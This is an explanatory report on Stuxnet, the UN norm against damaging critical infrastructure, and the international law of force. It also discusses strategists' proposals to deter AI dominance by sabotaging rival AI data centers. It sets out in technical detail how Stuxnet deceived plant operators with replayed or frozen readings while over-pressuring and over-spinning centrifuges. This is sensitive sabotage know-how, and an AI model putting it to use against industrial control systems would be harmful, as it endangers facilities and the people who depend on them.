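# Stuxnet, the UN norm on critical infrastructure, and digital sabotage of AI data centers

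## What are cyber norms, and what counts as critical infrastructure?

Stuxnet was malicious software that damaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz, in Iran. It remains the best-known case of digital sabotage, which is the deliberate damage, disruption or corruption of a facility or its output through its computer systems. Few governments protested when security researchers exposed it in 2010. Press reports attributed it to the United States and Israel. In 2015 a United Nations group of experts from 20 states, including the United States and Israel but not Iran, recommended that states not intentionally damage critical infrastructure by digital means in breach of their international obligations. More recently, some strategists have proposed that governments deter one another from seeking dominance in artificial intelligence by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects.

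Together, these facts suggest hypocrisy but don't prove it. A government could back the 2015 recommendation in good faith and still believe that it does not cover a uranium plant, or that sabotaging one broke no law. Whether that position is defensible depends on a few terms that diplomats and lawyers use more narrowly than other people do.

### Norms, treaties and custom

In the broad sense that Henriksen (2019), in *The end of the road for the UN GGE process*, gives the word, a norm is a widely accepted way of behaving among the members of a group, and law is its formal variety. UN diplomats who work on cyber issues mean something weaker. Until 2013 they discussed norms and international law under a single agenda item. The group that met in 2014 and 2015 split the two, as Kastelic (2026), in *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour*, recounts, and reserved "norm" for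 a voluntary, non-binding expectation. (Delegates still run the two together, he adds, which is one reason the debate is hard to follow.)

That group was a Group of Governmental Experts, or GGE, one of six small state-appointed bodies that have worked on the subject. Its members set out eleven norms, all using the word "should", in paragraph 13 of the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015). Paragraph 13(f), or norm (f), is against damaging critical infrastructure and serves here as the example of a voluntary political norm. The experts described norms as expectations that other countries can use to assess a state's activities and intentions, and wrote that norms do not seek to prohibit anything that international law otherwise allows. The General Assembly then adopted, without a vote, a resolution calling on all members to be guided by the report.

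A state that breaks a voluntary norm may harm its reputation or lose trust, but breaking the norm is not in itself a legal wrong. Under the *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), drafted by the UN's International Law Commission, an act is internationally wrongful only if it is attributable to a state and breaches one of that state's international obligations. A voluntary norm creates no such obligation, though the same conduct may violate another rule that does.

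Support for the eleven norms has widened since 2015. The Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG), the UN cyber talks open to all member states from 2019 to 2025, reaffirmed them in its *UN OEWG 2021-2025 Final Report* (2025). The Global Mechanism, the permanent forum that succeeded the OEWG in 2026, has inherited them. Kastelic finds no state on record explicitly opposing the norms in the most recent round of OEWG talks. Some delegations, including Cuba and Iran, questioned their legitimacy, and others doubted that voluntary norms work at all and wanted binding rules.

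A treaty rule, by contrast, binds every state that has consented to the treaty. The most important example for sabotage is Article 2(4) of the *UN Charter*, under which members "shall refrain" from threatening or using force against another state's territory or political independence. "Shall" marks an obligation, so a member that disregards it has broken the law, whatever its reasons.

Customary law binds states without any signed text. The UN General Assembly's *Identification of customary international law* (2018) sets out the standard two-part test. First, there must be a general practice among states that is sufficiently widespread, representative and consistent, though it need not be old. Second, states must follow the practice out of a sense of legal right or obligation, which lawyers call *opinio juris*. For example, governments everywhere roll out carpets for visiting presidents,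 but this is not customary law because none of them believes the law requires it.

Lawyers infer opinio juris from evidence such as public statements, diplomatic letters and official legal opinions. A failure to react to a practice over time may also be evidence that states accept it as law, but only if they were in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. A resolution of an international organization cannot create custom on its own, so the General Assembly did not turn the eleven norms into law by telling members to be guided by them. Its resolution may still have supplied evidence for a rule that practice and belief could one day establish.

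The right of an injured state to take countermeasures is an example of custom. The International Law Commission wrote it into Article 49(1) of its Articles on State Responsibility. The Articles are not a treaty, but lawyers generally consider this provision to reflect customary law, according to Chatham House, a London research institute.

### Force, countermeasures and attribution

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act, short of force, that a state may take to make another state stop a wrong against it. For example, if one government's hackers keep shutting down a neighbor's water supply, the neighbor might refuse landing rights that it owes the first state's airlines under a treaty. The refusal would ordinarily breach the treaty, but as a countermeasure it is not wrongful. The treaty obligation stays in force, according to a United Nations commentary on the Articles. After Iran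 endorsed the militants who took over the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice took note of the United States' right to resort to countermeasures against Iran.

A state may not use force as a countermeasure. Article 50 of the same Articles keeps the Charter's prohibition on the threat or use of force in place, so a state that wants to reply with missiles needs a different justification.

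That justification is self-defense. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter prohibits the use of force. Article 51 allows a state that suffers an armed attack, which is a grave use of force, to defend itself, alone or with allies, until the Security Council has taken the necessary measures. The Charter defines neither "use of force" nor "armed attack", but on the usual reading some uses of force are too minor to justify military action in return. Many other hostile acts involve no force but may still be unlawful, and most cyber operations probably belong in this group.

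Governments disagree about how these thresholds apply to computer code, and that disagreement caused a negotiation to fail. The fifth GGE ended in June 2017 without a report, and according to Henriksen the official sticking points were explicit references to self-defense, countermeasures and the law of armed conflict. Cuba's representative objected to treating malicious use of computer technology as equivalent to an armed attack, because he feared this would license powerful states to strike weaker ones. Henriksen finds the objection difficult to accept, because earlier groups had agreed that the Charter applies to cyberspace, and the Charter includes self-defense.

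These remedies are of little use to a victim that does not know whom to blame. Attribution means establishing who is responsible for an operation, and it can be technical, legal or political. Technical attribution means tracing the machines, the code and the people behind them. Legal attribution means determining whether those people's conduct counts as the conduct of a state. Political attribution is a government's decision to name a culprit, publicly or privately, and a government may decide not to even when it is confident who was responsible.

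The *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* set out several tests for legally attributing conduct to a state. A state is responsible for its own organs, such as an army or an intelligence agency, even when they exceed their instructions. It is also responsible for private persons who act on its instructions or under its direction or control, and for conduct that it later acknowledges and adopts as its own. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021) cautions that a state is not responsible for an incident merely because it came from that state's territory or infrastructure. The report recommends that victims weigh the technical evidence together with the incident's scale, impact and wider context before deciding on its source.

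### What counts as critical infrastructure

Critical infrastructure consists of facilities and systems whose loss would seriously harm a society. This is a working definition, as are all the others in use, because states have never agreed on a common one, as Kastelic points out in *International Cooperation to Mitigate Cyber Operations against Critical Infrastructure*. He defines it as assets essential to maintaining the functions vital to a society's well-being. The members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a security bloc that includes China and Russia, use a broader definition that covers state facilities, systems and institutions whose disruption may directly affect national security, including the security of individuals and of society.

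States have no shared definition of critical infrastructure, but they agree that each state designates its own. The Security Council affirmed this rule in a 2017 resolution, and the 2021 United Nations report by governmental experts applies it to norm (f). The report gives examples of sectors that can qualify, including energy, water and sanitation, education, finance, transport, telecommunications, health care and elections. It adds that the list does not prevent states from designating other infrastructure and does not condone attacks on anything it omits.

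Governments classify infrastructure by its purpose, by what would happen if it failed, or by both. They typically begin with sectors and work down to individual assets, such as a particular substation or pumping plant. The results vary with the country's economy. Mauritius, whose economy depends partly on tourism, has treated it as critical. A state may even list an asset abroad if its society depends on that asset.

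The arrangement respects sovereignty, but it makes restraint harder, because a government considering an operation abroad may not know what the target state has designated. Lists of specific assets are sensitive and often secret. The 2015 experts tried to ease the problem by encouraging states to publish the categories they consider critical. The rule also doesn't stop a state from designating a large part of its economy. Kastelic advises against this because a longer list generally means that the government and infrastructure operators have to spend more on protection.

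That duty to protect comes from norm (g), the companion to norm (f). Norm (g) says that states should defend their own critical infrastructure against digital threats. According to Digital Watch's *UN Cyber Norm G*, putting this norm into effect means designating the infrastructure, setting security measures for it and planning how to restore service after an incident. Designation therefore has domestic consequences even if foreign governments ignore it.

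### Four ways to interfere with a water utility

People use "cyberattack" for nearly anything an intruder does to someone else's computers, so the word leaves the outcome unclear. The same break-in at a water utility, for example, can lead to four quite different outcomes.

In espionage, the intruder copies information such as network diagrams, passwords or the pumping schedule, and the water plant keeps running as before. Disruption stops the service for a time. The intruder might lock the operators out of their control screens so that the pumps shut down. Taps then run dry until the staff regain control or work the equipment by hand, but the plant is undamaged. Estonia experienced a similar disruption in 2007, when a cyber operation cut the population off from online banking without physically damaging the country's network infrastructure.

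Destruction leaves equipment broken. At the utility, an intruder with access to the controls could run a pump dry until it seizes, or open and close valves fast enough to send pressure surges through the mains. Even after the software was restored, the water would stay off until somebody replaced the pump.

The fourth kind, corruption of data, can be the hardest to notice. The intruder changes information that the operators or their machines rely on, such as the reading from a chlorine sensor. Every screen looks normal and the plant keeps running, but the dosing system puts too much or too little chlorine into the water. The harm may surface days later in a hospital. Even after the staff find the false reading, they have to work out which other records they can trust.

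Digital sabotage covers disruption, destruction and corruption, but not espionage. Real operations mix the categories (Stuxnet paired physical damage with false readings), and spying is usually the first stage of the other three. A utility that finds an intruder in its network may therefore be unable to tell whether the intruder is only spying or preparing sabotage. Kastelic quotes the International Committee of the Red Cross on how hard it is to know how far intruders have reached into infrastructure, or whether they have left a hidden way back in to use later as a kill switch.

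### AI data centers and training runs

An AI data center is a facility of specialized processors, with the power supply and cooling to keep them running, that companies or governments use to train AI models, to run finished models for users, or both. A training run is the computation that produces a model, and it often lasts weeks or months. Software repeatedly passes enormous amounts of data through the model, measures its errors, and slightly adjusts its internal numbers, called weights. Engineers save copies at intervals so that they do not lose the whole run in a crash. The run produces a file of weights, which is the most valuable thing in the data center and can be copied to other sites.

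*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter bids for AI dominance by being ready to disable the projects behind them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) summarizes the means as covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical strikes.

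## What did Stuxnet do to the centrifuges at Natanz?

Stuxnet contained two attack routines for the centrifuges at Natanz's Fuel Enrichment Plant. An early one closed valves to raise the gas pressure inside the machines, and a later one changed how fast they spun. Researchers who analyzed the code largely agree on what it would do to a plant with the setup it was written for. They disagree about how many centrifuges it broke and whether the losses slowed Iran's nuclear program.

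### How a centrifuge and a cascade work

Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Almost all the rest is uranium-238. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, and a weapon needs roughly 90 percent. The two isotopes behave alike chemically, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by mass, which differs by only about 1 percent.

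A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas. The operator converts the uranium to uranium hexafluoride gas and feeds it at very low pressure into a tall, thin-walled tube called the rotor. As the rotor turns, the gas presses outward, and the slightly heavier molecules that contain uranium-238 concentrate slightly near the wall. The gas closer to the center is therefore slightly richer in uranium-235. One pipe carries off this enriched gas (the "product") and another the depleted gas (the "tails").

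One machine achieves very little, so engineers connect many of them into a cascade. The centrifuges in a stage work side by side and share pipes. Each stage sends its product on to the next stage for more enrichment and its tails back to the previous one for another try. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, counts 164 centrifuges in 15 stages in each Natanz cascade of the time, with fresh gas entering at stage 10. (Ralph Langner is a German specialist in industrial control systems who analyzed Stuxnet's code in 2010.)

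Iran's centrifuge, the IR-1, is fragile. It is based on a European design from around 1970 that the Pakistani nuclear trafficker A. Q. Khan stole. Its aluminum rotor spins at about 63,000 revolutions per minute, and as it accelerates, it passes through several critical speeds at which it vibrates and can break. Higher gas pressure also strains the rotor. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) cites officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, who said that up to 10 percent of the machines could fail in a year even in normal operation.

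Iran responded by designing the plant to keep running when centrifuges failed. When a centrifuge began to vibrate, fast valves isolated it from its neighbors so that technicians could replace it while the rest of the cascade kept running. Official photographs of President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad's visit in 2008 show a control screen with two centrifuges marked as isolated, which suggests that the plant's staff were not embarrassed by such failures. Pressure rises in a stage when several of its centrifuges are isolated, so each stage also had an exhaust valve to release the excess gas. Langner argues that Iran could not have kept enriching without this protection system, which was the first thing Stuxnet attacked.

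### Getting in and finding the target

The control systems at Natanz had no connection to the internet. Small industrial computers, called controllers, ran the valves and motors and, like most controllers of this kind, had no screens or keyboards. Engineers programmed them by plugging in ordinary Windows computers, often laptops. Anyone who could infect one of those laptops could reach a controller without breaking in over a network.

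No public forensic record establishes exactly how Stuxnet got into Natanz. The security company Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011), the most detailed early study of the code, suggested that a contractor or an insider may have carried the malware in on a removable drive, but labeled this speculation. Langner thinks someone had to install the early version on an engineer's machine or open an infected project file there. The later version could copy itself through local networks and on USB sticks. He infers that the attackers had lost their trusted carrier or needed to reach equipment that other people had installed.

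Each copy of the later version of Stuxnet kept a log of the computers it had passed through, and Symantec used these logs to trace about 12,000 infections back to five organizations, all with a presence in Iran. The attackers infected these organizations in several waves between June 2009 and May 2010. Langner thinks they were contractors, whose security was weaker than the plant's and whose staff would sooner or later carry an infected laptop or USB stick into the plant, possibly without knowing it.

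The malware spread freely but sabotaged only certain systems. It checked for two types of Siemens controller, and then for a particular installation around them. In 2013 Symantec analyzed a complete copy of the early version and found that it read the labels of the valves, pumps and sensors in the plant's software. The code was written for modules numbered A21 to A28, with up to 18 cascades per module, each with 164 centrifuges in 15 stages. This matches the published layout of Natanz, including the module numbers, so Natanz was almost certainly the target.

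The later version looked instead for at least 33 frequency converters, devices that set the speed of an electric motor, from either of two manufacturers, one Finnish and one Iranian. It then monitored them for about 13 days to confirm that the motors were running between 807 and 1,210 cycles per second (Hz). The link to Natanz is weaker here because Albright and colleagues could not confirm that the plant used either make of converter, and the IAEA did not know which ones Iran had installed. They did find that one frequency in the code, 1,064 Hz, nearly matches the IR-1's nominal frequency, which a senior official close to the IAEA gave as 1,065 Hz.

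### The valve attack

The earlier routine ran on the Siemens S7-417, a large controller that handled the valves and pressure sensors of up to six cascades, or 984 centrifuges. It seems to have been ready by 2007, when somebody submitted a sample to a public virus-scanning service, but no antivirus company understood it then. *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), a study by the Institute for Science and International Security, where Albright and his co-authors worked, dates the attack to late 2007, when Iran was setting up its first module of about 2,950 centrifuges.

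After infecting a controller, the code waited about 30 days for the cascades to settle into steady operation. It then recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and played them back in a loop to the operators' screens and any alarm software. The plant's own control program kept running, but it worked from the false readings and its commands no longer reached the equipment. Operators could not have changed a valve setting during the attack.

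While the recording played, the code closed most of the valves that let gas out of the centrifuges but left the feed open, so gas built up inside. It also kept the exhaust valves shut, disabling the protection Iran had built against this problem. An attack could last about two hours, after which the code restored normal operation and waited again.

It is unclear how much damage the attackers wanted. Symantec found that the code was written in the expectation that pressure would reach five times the normal level, which could seriously damage the equipment and turn the gas solid. Langner points out that solidified gas would have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once and made it clear to Iran's engineers what had happened. Because the code monitored pressures and the condition of the machines very closely, he infers that the attackers meant to stop well before that point. He thinks they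 wanted to strain the rotors so that they would break early, perhaps weeks after the attack, and the failures would look like more of the usual trouble. The two readings are not far apart, since pressure too low to solidify the gas could still ruin a rotor.

Neither Symantec nor Langner knows whether the valve attack worked. It depended on so many details of the plant that changing the number of centrifuges or stages would have disabled it, and Iran later changed both. In 2009 the attackers switched to a different method. The later version still contained the valve routine but did not run it. The attackers may have left the routine in by mistake, and it gave investigators much of their evidence about the target.

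### The rotor attack

The later routine ran on a smaller controller, the S7-315, which set the motor speeds for the 164 centrifuges of a single cascade. After observing for 13 days, the routine sent commands to raise the motor frequency to 1,410 Hz in a 15-minute phase, then let normal operation resume. About 27 days later, it sent commands to lower the frequency to 2 Hz and raise it back to 1,064 Hz, which took 50 minutes. It then alternated between these two sequences, waiting about 27 days before each one. Symantec's dossier gives all three frequencies for the variant of the routine that targeted Finnish converters.

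An increase from 1,064 to 1,410 Hz is about a third, which may not sound like much. But the stress in a spinning rotor grows with the square of its speed. Consider a small piece of the rotor wall with mass m, moving at speed v around a circle of radius r. To stay on the circle it needs an inward force of mv²/r, and the rest of the wall has to supply that force by pulling on it from both sides. For a thin tube this works out to a stretching stress of

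σ = ρv²

where ρ is the density of the metal. The density does not change, and v rises in proportion to the frequency. The ratio of the two stresses is therefore

(1,410 / 1,064)² ≈ 1.325² ≈ 1.76

so the high setting raises the stress by about 76 percent. The table sets out the same calculation for the other speeds, with wall speeds from Albright and colleagues except in the last row, which follows from the rotor's radius of about 5 centimeters.

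| Setting | Frequency | Revolutions per minute | Wall speed | Stress relative to nominal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran's usual running speed | 1,007 Hz | 60,420 | 316 m/s | 0.90 |
| Nominal speed | 1,064 Hz | 63,840 | 334 m/s | 1.00 |
| High setting | 1,410 Hz | 84,600 | 443 m/s | 1.76 |
| Low setting | 2 Hz | 120 | 0.6 m/s | close to 0 |

Albright and colleagues put the mechanical limit of the IR-1's aluminum rotor at 440 to 450 meters per second, so a rotor at the high setting would have been close to breaking apart. For aluminum with a density of about 2,800 kilograms per cubic meter, the formula gives a stress of roughly 310 megapascals at nominal speed and 550 at the high setting. High-strength aluminum of this type breaks at around 570.

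It is less clear that any rotor reached that speed. The code instructed the Finnish converters to speed up by about 0.35 Hz per second, or some 317 Hz over 15 minutes. Albright and colleagues calculate that a centrifuge starting from 1,064 Hz would have reached 1,381 Hz, and one starting from Iran's usual 1,007 Hz only 1,324 Hz. Because stress rises with the square of speed, these speeds would produce about 1.68 and 1.55 times the nominal stress. That may leave the metal intact, though they add that both speeds may lie above a resonance at which the rotor would break anyway.

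Resonance is also the only way the low setting could do harm, because slowing a rotor reduces the stress on its wall. A rotor that nearly stops and then returns to full speed crosses its critical speeds twice, and it could break each time. Langner assumes the centrifuges did nearly stop. Albright and colleagues think the centrifuges may have slowed so gradually that they lost less than 200 Hz in the 50 minutes. If so, this half of the attack was much gentler than the 2 Hz setting suggests.

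During the rotor attack, Stuxnet suspended the plant's own control program. That program updated the speed values in the controller's memory, so any screen that displayed them would have kept showing the last values from before the attack. Rotor speed is normally constant, so a frozen number looked right. This would have deceived the operators with far less effort than replaying recorded readings, which many accounts wrongly describe as part of the rotor attack. According to Langner, only the valve attack used a recording, and the smaller controller targeted in the rotor attack could not have run it in that form.

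The rotor attack was also easier to discover. It halted the plant's control code for up to an hour at a time, which an engineer with the right diagnostic tools would eventually have noticed. Langner suggests that staff could have heard the attack if they had taken off their ear protection in the cascade hall while 164 centrifuges slowed down and sped up again. The self-copying part of the new version used four Windows flaws that Microsoft had not yet fixed and digital certificates stolen from two companies. These helped it spread but also made it conspicuous to antivirus researchers. VirusBlokAda, a small Belarusian antivirus company, reported it in June 2010.

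Langner concludes that the attackers never meant to wreck the plant in a single attack. They left the protection system running during the rotor attack, although they had code that could disable it, and they struck only about once a month. He describes Stuxnet as a low-yield weapon, meant to shorten the life of the centrifuges and make Iran's engineers doubt their own competence. This explanation fits the code well, but it is an inference about motive, and it would count even modest damage as success.

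### How many centrifuges broke?

The public evidence of damage is indirect and comes mainly from the IAEA's quarterly reports, in which inspectors recorded how many cascades were running. Albright and colleagues compiled the figures. The most striking change was in A26, the plant's second module, which had 18 cascades.

| Date | Enriching | Under vacuum but not enriching | Disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
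| August 12, 2009 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| November 2, 2009 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| January 31, 2010 | 6 | 1 | 11 |
| May 24, 2010 | 6 | 7 | 5 |

Between early November 2009 and the end of January 2010, Iran disconnected 11 cascades holding 1,804 centrifuges. Albright and colleagues estimate that Iran replaced about 1,000 broken centrifuges at around this time, equivalent to about six cascades and more than a tenth of the 8,692 centrifuges installed at the plant's peak. They consider Stuxnet a reasonable but unproven explanation for the losses.

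The timing supports them. Symantec's earliest sample of the rotor version dates from June 2009, and the malware could then have taken months to reach the controllers. Ahmadinejad said in November 2010 that foreign software had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges." Ali Akbar Salehi, who headed Iran's atomic energy organization, said a virus had reached the country's nuclear sites a little over a year earlier, but claimed that Iran had caught it before it did any harm.

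Badly made or badly assembled centrifuges could also explain the breakdowns in module A26. Albright and colleagues find this possible but odd, because the module had run well at first and the one built before it kept running. However, the older module's lack of comparable damage is also hard to explain if Stuxnet was the cause. Perhaps that module had different converters, the malware never reached it, or Iran replaced the broken machines before inspectors noticed.

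Langner has no doubt about what the code was for, but he is cautious about whether it caused the problems in the 2009 inspection reports. Nobody has published how many controllers Stuxnet infected, so in principle those problems could have had a completely different cause. The code shows what the attackers were trying to do, and the inspection reports show that centrifuges went out of service, but no public document connects a particular broken rotor to a particular infected controller.

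Even if Stuxnet broke all 1,000 machines, it may not have hurt Iran's enrichment program much. Output of low-enriched uranium rose in the three months when the cascades in A26 were coming offline. Iran also had plenty of spares. Langner counts about 4,000 centrifuges in operation in the summer of 2010 and another 5,000 in stock. He compares this with Pakistan, which lost 4,000 centrifuges to an earthquake in 1981 and still built a bomb. Nonetheless, he estimates that Stuxnet set the program back by two years.

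Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, rejects the idea of a setback. She calls the evidence of Stuxnet's impact "circumstantial and inconclusive" and finds the 2009 version neither very effective nor well timed. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?*, she relies on the IAEA's physical inventory, which shows the plant's performance improving every year, including the period of the supposed damage. She also argues that Stuxnet may have been a net benefit to Iran, if Iran wanted a bomb or the ability to build one, because it taught the Iranians to protect their facilities and let them progress quietly while the rest of the world believed the program was in trouble.

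Lindsay, a political scientist, expressed a milder version of this skepticism in the journal *Security Studies* in 2013. He accepts that Stuxnet disrupted enrichment, and calls it the first computer network attack known to have caused physical damage across international boundaries. But he concludes that it produced at best "a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate," as quoted in a Cato Institute commentary. He also concludes that such weapons are hard to build and slightly increase the power of states that are already strong.

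These positions conflict less than they appear to, because they rest on different comparisons. Barzashka compares the plant with its own past and finds that it grew. The claim of a two-year setback compares the plant's growth with what it would have been without Stuxnet, and she concedes that it might have been faster. The inspection data alone cannot show how much faster. The same commentary notes that Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium rose from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, but a stockpile rises whenever a plant is running, so the increase is little evidence for or against a delay of a few months during that period.

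The monthly production rate is better evidence, and it is mixed. The rate rose after November 2009 and then held steady, but it stayed far below what the IR-1 was designed to achieve. After February 2010, Iran also had to feed in more gas for each kilogram of enriched uranium. Albright and colleagues don't know whether Stuxnet caused this. The data are compatible with the loss of about a thousand centrifuges and some months of inefficient operation. They give little support to a delay of years, and even less to the security company Kaspersky Lab's claim that Stuxnet may have set Iran back five years or more.

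### Spread beyond the plant

By September 29, 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers in more than 155 countries. Roughly 60 percent were in Iran. The count includes only computers that contacted the attackers' servers after July 20, when Symantec began monitoring the traffic, so it leaves out machines without an internet connection. It probably also misses infections in Iran from August 22 on, when new ones stopped appearing in the data, most likely because Iran had blocked connections to the servers.

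Contractors carried Stuxnet out of Natanz. It spread within local networks and on USB sticks, and never picked out random addresses on the internet, as many worms do. A contractor who worked at Natanz would have had other customers, perhaps a cement plant, which had other contractors, some of whom connected to distant offices. Langner shows that Stuxnet could not have escaped as a popular story claims, through a programming error when an engineer connected his laptop to an infected controller and then to the internet. An infected controller held only the sabotage code and none of the code that copied Stuxnet from one computer to another.

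The attackers probably expected this. Stuxnet sent them the names and addresses of infected computers, from which they could have learned about the contractors' other clients and even about nuclear sites they had not known of. Most owners of infected machines only had to remove the malware, because its sabotage routines stayed inactive without the right controllers and equipment. But the attackers could not have called the operation off. Langner finds nothing in the code that would have let them disable Stuxnet on an infected controller, and after Iran cut off their servers in August 2010, every remaining copy ran on its own.

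Langner warned in 2013 that other attackers would study Stuxnet's methods and apply them to easier targets, such as power stations with standard equipment. In September 2026 an unidentified researcher published a reconstruction of Stuxnet's source code, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researcher reverse-engineers infamous Stuxnet malware source code*.

### Who made it?

The code suggests that a state built Stuxnet. Symantec estimated that five to ten core developers may have needed six months to write and test it, not counting managers and quality testers. A large criminal group could have assembled such a team, but not the necessary knowledge and test equipment. The developers knew the layout of the cascades and the configuration of the valves, and apparently also the make of the converters, which even the IAEA's inspectors had not learned. Langner argues that they must have tested the attacks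 on a working cascade of IR-1 centrifuges filled with uranium hexafluoride, because empty centrifuges respond differently. Only a few governments could have built such a cascade, and not all of them had a reason to.

None of this identifies a particular government, and the case against the United States and Israel rests mostly on journalism. In June 2012 the *New York Times* published an excerpt from *Confront and Conceal*, a book by its reporter David Sanger, which attributed Stuxnet to the two countries and described it as part of a wider covert campaign against Iran's nuclear program. Middleton (2016), in *Stuxnet*, notes that Sanger relied on current and former American, European and Israeli officials, and that many people had suspected the two governments long before. The operation's alleged code name was Olympic Games.

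Officials who describe a secret program to a reporter may be well informed, but they may also want credit for it. Langner was struck that Sanger's sources seemed so eager to boast, and took this as a sign that the people behind Stuxnet did not regard it as a failure. The sources' account fits the technical evidence, including the attackers' resources and detailed knowledge of the plant. But readers cannot question these officials, and the operation's documents remain secret.

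Dutch newspapers later reported that a human agent had gained access to the plant. This would fit Langner's inference that somebody had to install the early version by hand, but it too is a press account, not an official finding. Neither the United States nor Israel has officially acknowledged making Stuxnet, so lawyers who ask whether the operation was legal must first assume who carried it out.

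## Did Stuxnet break international law?

Stuxnet probably broke international law if a state was behind it. Breaking another country's machines by computer has much the same result as breaking them with explosives, and the best-known group of experts to consider Stuxnet agreed that it was an act of force. None of the exceptions to the UN Charter's ban on force fits the Natanz attack well. Whether Stuxnet was illegal also matters for norm (f), because the norm covers only damage contrary to a state's international obligations.

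### Was it a use of force?

Lawyers have proposed three tests for whether a cyber operation counts as force, based on its instrument, its target or its effects. The international lawyer Duncan Hollis applied all three to Stuxnet in a January 2011 blog post on Opinio Juris, *Could Deploying Stuxnet be a War Crime?*

The International Court of Justice has held that the Charter's rules on force apply whatever the weapon, so Stuxnet could count as force even though it was software. Releasing nerve gas in a foreign city would obviously be force, although nothing explodes. Someone who thinks force requires military weapons could cite Article 41 of the Charter, which lists interrupting "telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication" among the measures that do not involve armed force, and could describe Stuxnet as interrupting communication between a controller and a centrifuge.

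If the target determines whether a cyber operation is a use of force, Stuxnet easily qualifies, because Iran regarded Natanz as critical to its national security. Hollis finds it hard to imagine the United States accepting another state's use of Stuxnet in American nuclear weapons plants. Under this test, however, even brief and harmless interference with a power company would be a use of force.

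Most lawyers judge whether a cyber operation is a use of force by its effects. Koh (2012) gave the best-known version of this test in a speech, *International Law in Cyberspace*. He said a cyber operation is a use of force if it causes the kind of physical damage that a bomb or missile would. His examples were a nuclear meltdown, a dam opened above a populated area, and plane crashes caused by disabling air traffic control. He added that lawyers must also consider the context, the actor, the target and the intent. Harold Koh was then the US State Department's legal adviser, and other agencies had cleared his speech, so Schmitt (2012) treats it as the US government's view.

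If a small missile had smashed 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz without hurting anyone, hardly any government would have doubted that this was force. Stuxnet destroyed about as many, if Albright and colleagues' estimate is right, so it was also force under Koh's test. This is awkward for the United States, because Koh gave his speech less than four months after the *New York Times* attributed Stuxnet to his own government and Israel. In *The Customary International Law of Cyberspace*, two US Cyber Command lawyers, Brown and Poellet (2012), also apply the ordinary law on force to physical destruction by computer, such as an operation that destroys a power plant's turbine.

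The main doubt is whether Stuxnet did enough damage. Koh spoke of "significant destruction," and nobody has proved how many rotors Stuxnet broke. If it broke only a few dozen, in a plant where machines often failed anyway, the comparison with a missile looks weak. The attackers' intent supports the comparison, since the code was plainly designed to damage centrifuges.

A NATO-accredited research center in Estonia brought together twenty scholars and practitioners to write the *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* (2013). They compared the scale and effects of a cyber operation with those of conventional force, and considered any act that damages or destroys objects a clear use of force. For operations without such damage, they listed eight factors that governments would probably weigh. Stuxnet rates high on some of these factors and low on others, because it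 intruded deeply into a guarded system but the harm was slow to appear and hard to measure. Even so, Schmitt, who directed the project, told The Washington Times (2013) that the experts were unanimous that Stuxnet was an act of force.

Governments have said less than the experts about whether Stuxnet was legal. Fidler (2012) observed in *Recent Developments and Revelations Concerning Cybersecurity and Cyberspace* that they had not treated Stuxnet as an illegal use of force, an armed attack or lawful self-defense, and their silence may affect the law.

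### Was it an armed attack?

The Tallinn experts split on whether Stuxnet was an armed attack, which determines whether Iran could have defended itself by force. Some thought the damage to the centrifuges was grave enough. Case law does not settle the question, because the International Court of Justice excludes a "mere frontier incident" but has suggested that an attack on a single military installation might qualify. Stuxnet may have destroyed a lot of property, but as far as anyone knows, it killed nobody.

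Dan Joyner, a law professor, argues in Arms Control Law's *Stuxnet an “Act of Force” Against Iran* that Stuxnet was an unlawful use of force but not an armed attack. In the comments, the legal scholar Marco Roscini agrees that it fell short of one. He thinks the threshold for an armed attack is justified because without it any shot fired could lead to a military response.

On this view Iran could take countermeasures but could not use force, so replying with destructive malware of its own would also have been illegal. Joyner suggests that Iran could lawfully have seized some American- and Israeli-owned merchant ships in the Strait of Hormuz and kept them as reparations, though he would not advise it. Roscini doubts that Iran could have justified even this, because the evidence against the US and Israeli governments was circumstantial. Joyner considers their role fairly well established, given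 what US officials had told the *New York Times*.

The United States itself recognizes no such threshold. Koh said that the right of self-defense potentially applies against any illegal use of force, provided that the response is necessary and proportionate. So if Stuxnet was an illegal use of force, Iran could have invoked self-defense under the US interpretation. But self-defense is for stopping an attack or preventing the next one, and security researchers exposed Stuxnet only in 2010, months after the centrifuges failed. By then an Iranian strike would have been retaliation, unless Iran had good reason to expect more sabotage.

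### Sovereignty and intervention

Even if Stuxnet did too little damage to count as a use of force, it may still have broken international law by violating Iran's sovereignty (its authority over its own territory) or the ban on intervening in another state's affairs.

According to Chatham House, the more widely accepted view is that sovereignty is a binding rule, and a state can breach it by remotely causing physical harm in another state's territory. Having to repair or replace equipment afterward is a strong sign of a breach. An operation that disabled centrifuges, even temporarily, would therefore probably be unlawful, whether or not it counted as a use of force.

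Other governments deny that there is such a rule. They regard sovereignty as the principle behind more specific prohibitions, such as the ban on the use of force, and think an operation breaks international law only if it breaches one of those. Britain has publicly taken this position, and France has publicly rejected it.

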